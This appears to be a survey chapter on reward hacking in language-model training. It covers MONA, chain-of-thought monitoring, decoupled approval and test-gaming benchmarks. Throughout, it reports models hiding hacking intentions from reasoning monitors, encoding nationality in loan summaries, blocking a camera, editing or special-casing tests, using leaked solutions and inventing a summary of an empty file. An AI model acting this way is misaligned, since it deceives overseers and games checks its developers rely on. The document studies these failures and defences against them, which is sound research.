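Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) that training only for correct answers can make solutions to grade-school maths problems harder to follow. They therefore trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger one, the prover, to write solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, the prover received a high reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. In the "sneaky" role, it received a high reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rated the same way, and these gave the verifier difficult examples to learn from in the next round.

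As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Both provers faced the same verifier, but an answer key determined which solutions could benefit from looking convincing. If only correct solutions can benefit, training encourages the policy to make sound work easy to check, whereas if only wrong ones can, training teaches it to deceive. Training for readability also reduced accuracy, since the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness.

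An answer key can't show whether the argument in a written proof holds. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a language model to judge whole proofs and uses its judgments to reward a proof-writing model. The judge can miss a real gap or report one that doesn't exist. To reduce false reports, the method adds meta-verification, a second check that examines the judge's criticisms. The proof-writing model also learns to look for faults in its own work and fix them before it finishes.

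As the proofs get harder to check, the developers use more computation to verify them, and the results become new training labels for the judge without human annotators. The judge so improves along with the policy. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge was fixed, so the policy had all of training to find its weaknesses. The model trained with the improving judge performed strongly in competition mathematics.

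The new labels still rest on impressions. If repeated verification keeps missing the same kind of gap, the judge will learn to accept it and the policy will learn that proofs with that gap are rewarded. A proof checker such as Lean avoids this risk, but someone must first write the problem and the proof in the checker's language.

### Scoring a model's private reasoning

Uesato and colleagues scored steps that were part of the solution itself. Many current models also write private reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of reward hacking. Process supervision could be extended to penalize bad intentions in that reasoning, but this would give the policy an incentive to stop writing them down.

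In October 2026, Google reported an example from an existing small training run, which it had analysed to estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning. The results appear in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was not part of any production model, so the results don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

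During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the decline.

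When the reward penalizes mentioning shortcuts, training can favor taking them silently. Suppose honest work receives an average reward of 0.6, a shortcut receives 0.9, and mentioning the shortcut reduces the reward by 0.5. A shortcut that the policy mentions then receives 0.4, less than honest work, but one it doesn't mention still receives 0.9. The penalty would discourage shortcuts only if the policy couldn't take them without writing about them.

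*CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025) found more generally that penalizing signs of reward hacking in a model's reasoning can help under light training, but under heavier training the model learns to hide its intentions and keeps hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should therefore train only on a model's final output, and never on its reasoning or on the methods they use to monitor it. Under this rule, developers could still reward clear steps in the solution that a user sees, while leaving the private reasoning unscored so that it remains evidence of how the model reached that solution.

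## Approving plans in advance instead of rewarding results

Penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts does not remove the reward for taking them. A more drastic remedy is to stop rewarding the results that shortcuts achieve. An *overseer* (whoever or whatever supplies the feedback) scores each action before anyone knows its outcome, and later success does not raise the score. On this view, the problem comes from rewarding results, and training on the overseer's impression prevents it.

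### Agents that do what an overseer would approve

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* illustrates the idea with a person, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur acts on predicted ratings.

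A goal-directed chess program looks for moves that win, while Arthur, the approval-directed agent, looks for moves that Hugh, his overseer, would think are good. If Arthur finds a brilliant sacrifice that Hugh would take for a blunder, he has no reason to play it. Arthur can therefore play no better than the weaker of the two, but this also protects Hugh, because Arthur gets no credit for reaching a goal by means Hugh can't follow. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by using the judgments Hugh would make if he had more time, powerful computers and many assistants. Hugh could also rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play Arthur should examine next.

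Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm with this approach. If Hugh doesn't care and rates actions superficially, Arthur becomes a careless worker. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide the problem from them.

The ratings still have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, but believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would give −1,000 to a crossing that ends in a collapse and 0 to a detour (these two numbers are invented), the expected rating of crossing becomes

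$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1000) = -9.01$$

and Arthur takes the detour.

Christiano was unsure whether such agents could match goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer. He also saw that an agent maximizing Hugh's ratings might find actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake.

### One step or several

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, turned the idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The paper distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step* reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In *multi-step* reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward through at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. A step might be one turn of a conversation or one request to a website.

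Multi-step hacks can be much harder to catch, because an early step can weaken the evaluation of a later one, or lead to situations that no overseer has seen before. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages them by crediting each action with the rewards that follow it:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big] \Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the sum and puts the overseer's approval in its place:

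$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \big)$$

The immediate reward $r^I$ can come from a check, such as a test that runs at once. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A policy can still learn long plans this way, but its only reward for thinking ahead comes from the overseer's forecasts.

RLHF on single chatbot replies comes close to MONA, since annotators approve one reply at a time and later events don't change the reward. MONA matters more for agents that take many actions. Scoring each step, as in process supervision, isn't enough by itself, because if training adds up the scores, an early step can be rewarded for making later steps easier to score well on.

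Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, the reward that training maximizes. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, that includes every later situation and reward, while under MONA it includes only the situation that the action immediately affects, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a later hack, even if it knows how, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

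The theorem describes what training rewards, so it can't guarantee how an agent will behave. The first half of a hack might look good on its own, or the agent might have acquired a tendency to hack from another part of its training.

### A model that writes its own tests

The main experiment gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, some control over its own grading. The model read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. It then saw those tests and wrote a program. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

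A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for whether their inputs were valid and their expected outputs correct. How well the tests covered the problem didn't affect this score, which had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. To measure true performance, Farquhar and colleagues used a separate set of high-quality tests that were kept out of training. They had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

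Both methods used the same scores. Ordinary training let the program's score affect how the model wrote tests, while MONA trained each step only on that step's score.

Suppose the model can write correct tests that are either thorough or trivial, and its program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones (again, the numbers are invented). Ignoring length, thorough tests lead to a total reward of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and trivial ones to 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, both kinds earn 0.1, so training favours neither.

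Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward but did worse on the held-out tests. After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods produced fairly competent programs, but the tests the models wrote already differed. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of each word in a string, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tried whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.

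By about 500 steps, the ordinary model was hacking openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, so its program passed by returning the list unchanged. A correct program would also have passed, but it would have received slightly less reward because it would have been a few characters longer. Later in training, the model's programs returned a constant. The MONA model sorted the list correctly and kept improving.

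Passing a test is normally a verified outcome, but here the policy controlled how often the check passed incorrect programs. Almost any program written to pass one easy test will also pass ten copies of it. The experiment shows that rewarding results can fail when earlier actions affect how training measures those results. It doesn't show that approval works better than rewarding results on a test suite the policy can't change.

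The set-up was also somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at these problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. This left room for improvement, but they think it also affected what the model tried during training. They confirmed that models trained with each method tried the hack, so the MONA model didn't avoid it merely because it never found it.

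### Coded loan summaries and a blocked camera

In a second experiment, the model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Changing only the stated nationality sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but barely affected the MONA model's. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

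The monitor mattered little. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. A policy can thus learn to encode its reasoning even when the reward doesn't penalize stating it openly.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized one step ahead pushed in a single box as intended, while agents that optimized further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent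 needed to optimize further ahead to do the task, but some settings still gave good performance without hacking. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that already had it when training began.

### When approval depends on results

An overseer could try to forecast better by simulating what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval for the summary. Training still optimized only one step at a time, and the policy no longer had any reason to coordinate with its own later step. The hack returned anyway, as the policy quickly learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would make the decision that nationality predicted.

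How much approval depends on results therefore matters as much as how far ahead training looks. In Farquhar and colleagues' account, the safest overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. This is very restrictive, so they usually prefer an overseer who predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Delegating the forecast to a prediction market is riskier. Traders might notice the coded nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier still, and if the overseer waits for the real result and rewards the action for it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

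More accurate forecasts can make the feedback worse, because a forecaster who predicts only the final score has no reason to mention that the agent will get it by cheating. Approval protects against hidden strategies only if the overseer can see why an action should help.

### Tampering with the approval itself

A policy may also be able to interfere with the approval score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied an agent that could inflate its feedback. Suppose an overseer values honest work at 1 and pressing a button at −1, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. Pressing it then earns 9, so ordinary training teaches the agent to press it, even if training optimizes only one step ahead.

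*Decoupled approval* separates the action the agent takes from the action the overseer scores, called the query. The policy draws both independently from the same probabilities, and training uses only the query's score. If the agent presses the button half the time, scores rise by 5 on average, whatever the query was. As a query, honest work then averages 6 and pressing the button 4, so honest work keeps its lead of 2.

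In the mathematics of the update, let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of query $k$ in situation $s$, and let $c$ be the inflation caused by the action taken. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

The last factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to one, so the inflation has no effect on average. In a simulated 3D environment, agents trained with standard algorithms learned to tamper, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did their task well.

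The proof assumes that tampering changes every score by the same amount. An agent that persuaded its overseer that pressing the button was admirable would raise the score for pressing it but not the score for the alternative. Decoupling therefore works better when the scoring mechanism is broken than when the agent has swayed the overseer's judgment.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. A policy that can flatter its overseer in one reply still earns approval for it, so the biases that RLHF can amplify remain. In the test-writing task, the model could also have hacked the reward in one step by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, but this depends on choosing steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, since a step that covers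 a whole project can also include every part of a hack.

The method may also reduce performance. During AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players thought one of the program's moves was a blunder and understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. An overseer who reacted the same way would have trained the policy not to play it.

In theory, the loss can be small. If the approval for each action equals the future reward an expert would earn from that point on, the MONA policy does at least as well as that expert from every situation. If the expert is optimal, so is the policy. But human overseers may not be able to give approval this accurate.

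Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect reward hacking and correct it before it did catastrophic harm. They would reserve the method for cases where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable and no monitor is good enough to catch them all. The decision to use MONA is difficult because developers who can see a multi-step hack can often fix the reward instead, and without seeing one they have little evidence that MONA is worth the loss of performance.

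The evidence is also limited to simple tasks built to contain a hack. Farquhar and colleagues tried another task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents explored collusion and did not settle on it, so there was no stable hack for MONA to prevent.

### The dispute over hindsight feedback

Liang and colleagues' results appear to contradict the case for approving plans in advance. Their chatbots served customers better with hindsight feedback, in which the evaluator learns the outcome before giving a rating. Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight feedback addresses flattery, a single-step problem, but can reward multi-step hacks. For future superhuman systems, they think it is safer to keep approving plans in advance and reduce flattery by other means, such as better tools for overseers.

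The two experiments differ in whether the policy could influence the later evidence. A chatbot can lie about whether a television has 8K resolution, but it can't change the television, so finding out the truth exposes the lie. In the loan task, the later evidence was a decision by a model that had read the policy's summary, so the overseer was waiting for a result that the policy had already influenced.

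Neither paper tested the other's problem. Liang and colleagues gave their chatbots no way to alter the products, and the MONA tasks used narrow approval scores that left little room for flattery. A real agent might face both problems, for example if it sells televisions and also handles complaints. If customers rate the sale at once, the agent is rewarded for false promises. Delaying the rating by a month might teach it to talk customers out of complaining.

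Some verified facts can help without creating this second problem. Before approving the sales pitch, an overseer can look up the television's features in a catalogue that the agent didn't produce. The overseer can then reject the false promise without waiting for its consequences. MONA rules out feedback from an action's observed results, but it lets the overseer check facts before approving the action.

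### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that this kind of short-sighted training had no clear safety benefit to justify its drawbacks. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied to him at the time.

Ngo first objected that approving plans in advance is too demanding for the overseer. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, but an overseer who approves plans in advance has to predict whether the email will work. Shah agreed that this was a disadvantage, but he pointed out that someone has to make predictions anyway when the consequences take decades, and he would rather trust the overseer's predictions than the agent's. He also expected overseers, with help from methods such as debate, to be more capable than the agents they train.

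Ngo also showed that the two kinds of training are formally interchangeable. For any approval function $M$, ordinary reinforcement learning has the same best policy if it uses the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. So an approval score can encourage any behaviour that some ordinary reward would. Shah agreed but saw no reason to make the conversion, since it would force the agent to work out again which actions deserve credit. The formula also shows where the protection comes from. It subtracts the best approval available in the next situation, which cancels any advantage from steering towards situations where approval is easy to win. A reward that simply pays for good results has no such term.

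Ngo's main concern was manipulation. He imagined a model that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer has to predict the rest in detail, and may then read the propaganda, fall for it and approve the paragraph that leads to it. Ngo doubted that an overseer who can't predict in that much detail could train an agent to do anything as intricate as building a rocket.

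Shah's central reply was that a small error in approval is less likely to lead to disaster than a small error in an ordinary reward. A slightly wrong reward can favour disastrous strategies, because gaining power helps with almost any goal. With approval, the overseer would have to approve the steps of the disaster. For example, a human overseer would not have approved of the way the game boat steered in circles to collect points. Ngo answered that an attentive human could correct an ordinary reward just as well. In his view, an overseer who approves whatever leads to the most berries will also approve of gaining power, if power leads to berries.

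Shah and Ngo came to agree that their disagreement was over whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they often can, because people judge many things by habits and rules. Ngo thought habits and rules would fail for agents that invent new strategies. They also agreed that short-sighted training can still produce an agent that plans far ahead to work out what its overseer will approve.

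The later experiments give some support to both Ngo and Shah. Hacking returned with simulated results, which fits Ngo's warning that an overseer who sees how events play out may reward manipulation. The main results fit Shah's view that approval can be useful without a detailed forecast. But the language-model tasks had only two steps and needed hardly any foresight, so they can't show whether approval could train an agent for something as complex as building a rocket.

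### Approval from a learned model

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval with more realistic imperfections. In the camera task, Farquhar and colleagues had calculated approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath instead used two simple models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and took the difference between their predictions as the approval.

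| Training | Blocked the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original paper. The third comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath cautions that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in that row may reflect incompetence rather than safety. Longer training might teach the agent the task or bring the hacking back.

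## Outcome-based reinforcement learning: answer keys, tests and proof checkers

Training on results has become standard, unlike training on approval alone, which remains experimental. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use RLVR successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed. Persuasive writing can't make a program accept a wrong number, but RLVR can still reward bad reasoning, rigged tests and guesses that the policy presents as knowledge.

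### From four answers to an update

One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The policy puts its final number in a box, so that a short program can find it and compare it with the key, 77. Suppose the policy writes these four solutions:

| Solution | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the eight primes and adds them | 77 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Adds them in a different order | 77 | 1 | +0.58 |
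| Counts 9 as a prime and forgets 2 and 7 | 77 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Leaves out 19 | 58 | 0 | −1.73 |

The last column applies the GRPO formula from the first section, with a mean reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The third solution is reinforced as strongly as the first because 9 happens to equal 2 + 7. The rarer result also gets more weight. Here it is the wrong answer, but in the earlier example with four programs it was the one that earned a reward.

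The policy then writes new solutions and the cycle repeats. Lambert notes that RLVR can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, while ordinary fine-tuning on example answers makes one or two passes. This repetition gives the policy time to turn an occasional success into a reliable skill, but also to find gaps in the check. The skill can carry over to new problems. In Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, the run with an answer check was the most accurate on them.

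### What each kind of check leaves open

Lambert writes that most developers don't use a reward model for maths and code, because models are robust to over-optimization in those domains. How robust they are depends on how their answers are checked.

Answer keys leave the most unchecked, since they ignore everything before the final answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared several scorers with an exact one on texts that state a decision and give reasons for it. A scorer based only on the decision ranked the worse text higher 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance. A reader may do better, since anyone who knows that 9 isn't prime can reject the third solution above.

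Even checking whether two answers match is difficult. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that the reliability of widely used answer checkers varied by 41 points, mostly because of differences in how they handled spaces, not mathematics. Some methods avoid matching and instead reward the policy for the probability it gives to the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that these rewards still give too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference.

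Unit tests run the policy's program instead of checking only its final answer, but a program can pass by treating the tested inputs as special cases. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* audited 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed a stricter set of tests and found real bugs in close to half. Some of the others were acceptable programs that a faulty stricter test had rejected. Comparing two test suites can therefore overstate how often a policy is rewarded for incorrect programs.

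Tests for agents, which act inside other software, can also miss repeated actions. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) altered records of successful runs to see what two benchmarks would accept. The benchmarks' checks rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the nine they passed had only harmless omissions. But all six runs that repeated an action passed the same tests as the correct runs. Training a policy on those tests would not discourage it from doing a job twice.

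A proof checker leaves the least unchecked, because it examines every step. But someone still has to translate the problem from ordinary mathematics into a formal statement, and the translation can be wrong. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A translator who overlooks this may write a theorem that is much easier than the intended one, or false. Lean would correctly accept a proof of the easier theorem, and the error would show up only if someone compared the formal statement with the original problem.

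### Waiting for events

Real events can also be used to check forecasts. A forecaster usually can't change who wins an election, so the result is very hard to game. But events are slow to arrive, and each one reveals little about the quality of a forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 30% of them don't happen.

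Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, avoided the wait by using events that had already happened, but only after the model's own knowledge ended. They trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions, and showed it only news published before a cutoff date. For each question the policy wrote four forecasts. If $p$ is the forecast probability, and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the reward was

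$$y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the four forecasts are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. The 90% forecast scores highest if the event happens, and the 30% forecast scores highest if it doesn't. The 70% forecast never scores highest on a single event, but it has the best average over many such events, at −0.61 against −0.69 for 50% and −0.76 for 90%. This property makes the reward a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster maximizes its average score by reporting its true beliefs.

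Turtel and colleagues tested the model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. With training, its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Lower is better, and the starting model barely beat the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The trained model also beat a version of Qwen3 seven times its size, which scored 0.211.

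Another language model read later news to decide how each event had turned out. The check therefore depended partly on how that model interpreted the news, but the model never saw the forecasts, so the policy couldn't sway its verdicts. The policy could still learn any regular mistake in those verdicts, such as a tendency to answer "no" when news coverage was thin.

Forecasting questions about past events can leak their answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, generated such questions from news articles and found that over 40% of the ones they selected contained the answer. Training without removing these leaks made the model a worse forecaster. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoided the problem by training on live events. Forecasts generally improved over its eight consecutive days of training.

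The GRPO formula can also spoil a proper scoring rule. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that dividing by the standard deviation can make the policy aim at the wrong probability. If $q(k)$ is the true probability of outcome $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is how much the group's scores vary when $k$ happens, training in large groups pulls forecasts towards

$$\tilde q(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k}$$

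Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and scores vary twice as much when it doesn't happen. The target becomes 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15), or about 82%. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the group's mean but leave out the division, as Turtel and colleagues had done. In their tests, putting the division back made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's favoured outcome was right, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

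### How often models game their tests

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways on its research-engineering tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites one case in which a model tricked the scoring program by replacing the function that reads the clock. A programmer who read the code would have a good chance of noticing the replacement.

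To make cheating unmistakable, Zhong and colleagues took programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification, for instance by requiring a count of 3 where the correct count was 2. They let the agents read and edit the tests, but told them to leave the tests unchanged, follow the specification and stop if they found a faulty test. An agent could pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate measured cheating.

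OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on bugs in real software projects when one expected value in the tests had been changed, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one changed value, it cheated on only 2.9%. Models used four methods: editing the tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, redefining equality so that every comparison succeeded, and counting calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input.

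On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest, which included an instruction to stop and explain any faulty test. The loosest prompt also included an instruction to pass all the tests, but the rate stayed above 85% when this was removed. On the larger tasks, providing a formal way to hand the problem to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered performance on the original tasks.

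Zhong and colleagues had language models inspect the attempts for cheating. The models caught 86 to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42 to 65% on the larger ones. A special case buried in a large project can pass for ordinary code, so it is harder to spot than an edited test. Errors that exploit a check can also get past a reader, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

These rates describe finished models, but *Maco-RL* (2026) reports how often a policy used leaked solutions during training. The policy was supposed to write code, but it found reference solutions that the developers had left in places such as version histories and software caches. In one early run, it used them in 12.3% of all attempts at one set of tasks and in 42.8% of the attempts that earned a reward. Attempts that used them were thus about five times as likely to earn a reward as those that didn't.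 The developers removed the leaks they found and protected the test files.

A reader of the finished code would probably have approved these solutions too, because copied reference code is usually correct. The reader would need the record of the policy's actions to see that it had looked up the answer. Training can therefore teach the wrong skill even when the code is good and passes its tests.

### Does RLVR make models game tests more?

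*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, using eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. All four models exploited the scoring more often after the training, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

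In one setting, models had to complete a list of tasks, but one task file was empty. The models had information that a program would check only whether every task had an answer in the right format. Some models invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. The made-up summary would pass the check and also fool any reader who didn't open the empty file.

The comparison has weaknesses. Some of the earlier models were too weak to complete the harder settings, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability. Some of the later models were also trained with reward models, and one had preference training. The smallest increase came from the pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of other trained models.

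A newer experiment, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), better isolates the effect of training. It gave each of two models with different character training either ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks or a version that rewarded hacking, then measured how often they cheated on Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks. After the ordinary training, cheating on the larger tasks fell below its starting level in both models. On the short problems, the rate was 0.5% in one model and had risen to 6.4% in the other, compared with 52% and 13%, respectively, after the training that rewarded hacking.

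RLVR therefore doesn't necessarily make models cheat. That depends largely on whether the training tasks reward cheating, and *Maco-RL* shows that developers can create such tasks by accident. Unreported leaks of this kind could explain much of the increase that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured, but their data can't confirm it.

### Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Training with even a flawless answer key can make a policy appear to know more than it does. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

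Right-or-wrong scoring encourages this. If a model is 20% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Subtracting a point for each mistake changes the average to

$$0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.6$$

so it becomes better to abstain. More generally, if developers want answers only when the model is more than a share $t$ confident, they can subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. A guess with confidence $c$ then earns $c - (1-c)\,t/(1-t)$ on average, which is positive exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. Kalai and colleagues want instructions to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust its caution to the task.

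They mainly criticize the benchmarks that developers compete on. Nine of the ten they examined score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The argument applies directly to RLVR, which uses the same scoring as its reward. If the only correct answer among four samples is a lucky guess, an honest "I don't know" in the same group gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong answer.

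This scoring penalizes abstaining but not stating uncertainty. A policy that gives its best guess and adds that it is only 20% confident gets the same reward as one that gives the guess alone, so the reward doesn't train it to state its confidence. A reader who sees an exact date without a warning will naturally assume the model knows it.

Proof checkers can encourage bluffing in a similar way. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) considers a model that must either prove a goal or show that no proof exists. When the checker rejects a proof, the failure could be an honest attempt at a provable goal or a bluff about an unprovable one, and the checker can't tell which. Both therefore earn the same reward, $D$. Let a valid refutation earn $E$ and an invalid one $F$, and let $p$ be the share of the policy's refutations that are valid. Refuting an unprovable goal pays better than bluffing only if

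$$p(E - F) > D - F$$

If developers give 0.3 points for a failed proof, 1 for a valid refutation and 0 for an invalid one, the policy scores higher by bluffing until more than 30% of its refutations succeed. Without the partial credit, an honest refutation is worth attempting if it has any chance of success.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy state a confidence $q$ with each answer, and score both. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

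$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is highest when the reported confidence $q$ equals $p$. That maximum is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the policy should choose the answer most likely to be correct and report its confidence honestly. For an answer with a 20% chance of being correct, the average reward is 0.04 if the policy reports 20% confidence and −0.45 if it reports 90%.

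The logarithmic score used for forecasts also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalty has no upper limit. If Damani and colleagues had subtracted it instead, an answer with a 20% chance of being correct, reported with 20% confidence, would have earned about −0.30 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, reported with zero confidence, would have earned 0, so training would have favored the wrong answer.

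The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the answers to many questions were uncertain. In the table below, calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The last two columns show averages over six other sets of questions.

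| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

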